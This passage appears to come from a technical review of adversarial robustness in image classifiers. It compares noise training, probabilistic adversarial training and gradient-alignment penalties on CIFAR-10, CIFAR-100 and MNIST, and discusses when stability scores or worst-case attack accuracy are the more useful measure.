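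### Does the reverse hold?

Noise training did not make models resistant to attack in PRBench, even the largest vision transformer, which was already very stable. At a limit of 0.12, its prediction stayed the same in 88 percent of noisy copies after ordinary training and 91 percent after noise training. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both versions to zero.

The ResNet-18 trained on the tail average looks like an exception, because it kept 41.8 percent accuracy under an attack with 10 gradient steps. But its accuracy fell to 33.5 percent with 20 steps and to zero under a different attack. A plausible explanation is that training had made the gradient a poor guide for the first attack without moving the errors much farther from the inputs.

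Much of the failure occurs because the noise is weak. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value has a standard deviation of only about 0.018. If the boundary is flat, a margin of 0.042 keeps 99 percent of noisy copies in the same class, while an attacker with the same limit per value can move the picture by up to 1.74. Training on such weak noise therefore does almost nothing to push the boundary beyond the attacker's reach.

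Stronger noise gives more protection. When Ford and colleagues trained on noise up to about 22 times as strong, the nearest known errors moved farther away. The PRBench results therefore show that training on noise within the attacker's limit is useless as a defence, but they do not establish how much protection stronger noise can give.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, set out to improve stability with a form of adversarial training. They describe adversarial examples as the overlap of two distributions. One, p, is Gaussian noise around the picture. The other, q, gives more probability to pictures on which the network has a high loss, in proportion to exp(cℓ) for a constant c. They want to push the two apart, so they maximise

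KL(p‖q) − log Z

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in q add up to 1. Written out, this expression equals −H − c·E[ℓ], where H is the entropy of the noise. Training cannot change H, so the ideal objective is just the average loss under noise.

A low average loss on noisy copies of an input provably guarantees a minimum stability. When the classifier misclassifies a copy, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. The share of copies it misclassifies is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If the average loss is 0.1, for example, the classifier misclassifies at most about 14 percent of the copies.

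In practice, the training procedure is quite different from plain noise training. For each picture, it starts from random noise and takes 100 gradient steps that raise the loss and bring the result closer to the original, adding a little noise at each step. The network then trains on the resulting images, giving slightly less weight to those with a high loss.

An appendix proves that with exact sampling, the procedure minimises a quantity between the average and the worst case, (1/λ)·log E[exp(λℓ)] with λ = 0.419, while giving less weight to vulnerable pictures. In the earlier example this quantity is 0.70. But the sampling is far from exact. With the published step size of 0.3, the standard sampling method would add noise of about 0.77 to each value at every step, whereas the procedure adds only 0.001. The procedure is therefore close to an ordinary attack with a penalty on distance, which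 makes the whole method close to adversarial training with that attack.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Stability at noise 0.1 | Stability at noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 40.6% | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

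Compared with PGD training, the new method raises stability under the strongest noise by 3.6 points but lowers accuracy under attack by 13 points. The gain is larger on CIFAR-100, where stability at noise 0.2 rises from 46.9 to 59.8 percent and accuracy under attack falls from 22.5 to 17.5 percent. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir left plain noise training out of the comparison, although it directly minimises their ideal objective.

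They attribute part of the gain to the weighting, which is meant to stop the network from concentrating on extreme cases. With the published setting, however, a picture with a loss of 10 gets only 1 percent less weight than one with a loss of 0. Removing the weights lowered stability at noise 0.2 by 3.1 points for one network on CIFAR-100 and made no difference for another. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to cause a gain of 3 points, and variation between training runs could explain it.

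The comparison adds something to PRBench. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training usually increases both stability and resistance to attack, but among adversarially trained networks, the most stable one can be among the easiest to attack.

### Aligning gradients with the data

Bell and colleagues tried to make a network more robust without training on noise or attacks. They had found that lines between pictures tend to cross the decision boundary at a slant, and they wondered whether training could change the boundary's direction. To test this, they needed data that lie in a known subspace, so they projected the 784-pixel MNIST digits onto a 28-dimensional subspace using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The digits remained recognisable, and an ordinary network classified 92 percent of them correctly.

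They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

ℓ + a · ‖∇‖ / ‖P∇‖

Here ∇ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, P∇ is its projection onto the data subspace, and a sets the weight of the penalty. The ratio is 1 if the gradient lies within the subspace and grows as more of the gradient lies outside it. It would be about 5.3 for a random direction in 784 dimensions.

In a linear classifier, for example, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace doesn't affect the scores of the projected digits, but an attacker can use it. Removing this part leaves every prediction on the data unchanged and multiplies the margin by ‖∇‖/‖P∇‖. With a flat boundary, the persistence grows by the same factor.

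Bell and colleagues compared four networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,568 units. One had ordinary training, one had the alignment penalty, one had adversarial training with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and one had both. They plotted accuracy against the strength of two attacks:

| Training | Under a one-step attack | Under a multi-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | lowest | lowest |
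| Alignment penalty | slightly better than ordinary | slightly better than ordinary |
| Adversarial | much better than alignment alone | much better than alignment alone |
| Both | better than adversarial alone | no similar gain over adversarial alone |

They consider the gain from alignment against the multi-step attack too small to call the network robust. They suggest that a flat subspace may be enough to defend against an attack that takes a single straight step, but not against one that can follow a curved path.

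Adversarial training also aligned the gradients with the data, though slightly less than the penalty did. The adversarially trained network was still much more robust, so alignment cannot be the main source of its robustness.

Bell and colleagues did not report persistence for these four networks. According to the linear argument, alignment should raise it. Measuring persistence would test that prediction and show whether the penalty makes the network more stable even where it fails to stop an attack.

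### Which measure suits which use?

Those who favour stability measures argue that most systems can tolerate rare errors if the overall error rate is low. Zhang and colleagues write that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. Robey and colleagues add that preparing a network for every perturbation worsens its performance for the sake of a few rare events. In PRBench, the network trained on uniform noise correctly classified about 100 more of every 1,000 unaltered pictures than the one trained with PGD. For a camera that sorts parcels and has no attacker, that is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for unnecessary protection.

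An attacker can search for the rare perturbations that cause errors instead of drawing them at random. Keeping the network secret does not reliably prevent this, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. A stability score is therefore the wrong measure when someone gains from an error and can choose the input, as with a spam filter or a face-recognition lock.

The case for measuring stability is stronger in debugging. Every ordinary and noise-trained CIFAR-10 network in the results above scores zero under AutoAttack, so a developer cannot use that score to tell which is better, but their stability at a noise limit of 0.12 ranges from 47 to 91 percent. A defender of worst-case testing can still point out that all these networks are equally useless against that attack.

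Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that aim at stability, since strong adversarial training improves both measures. Their results support this where the noise is strong or an attacker is likely. Under weak noise without an attacker, however, noise training classifies more pictures correctly than adversarial training and takes a tenth of the time.
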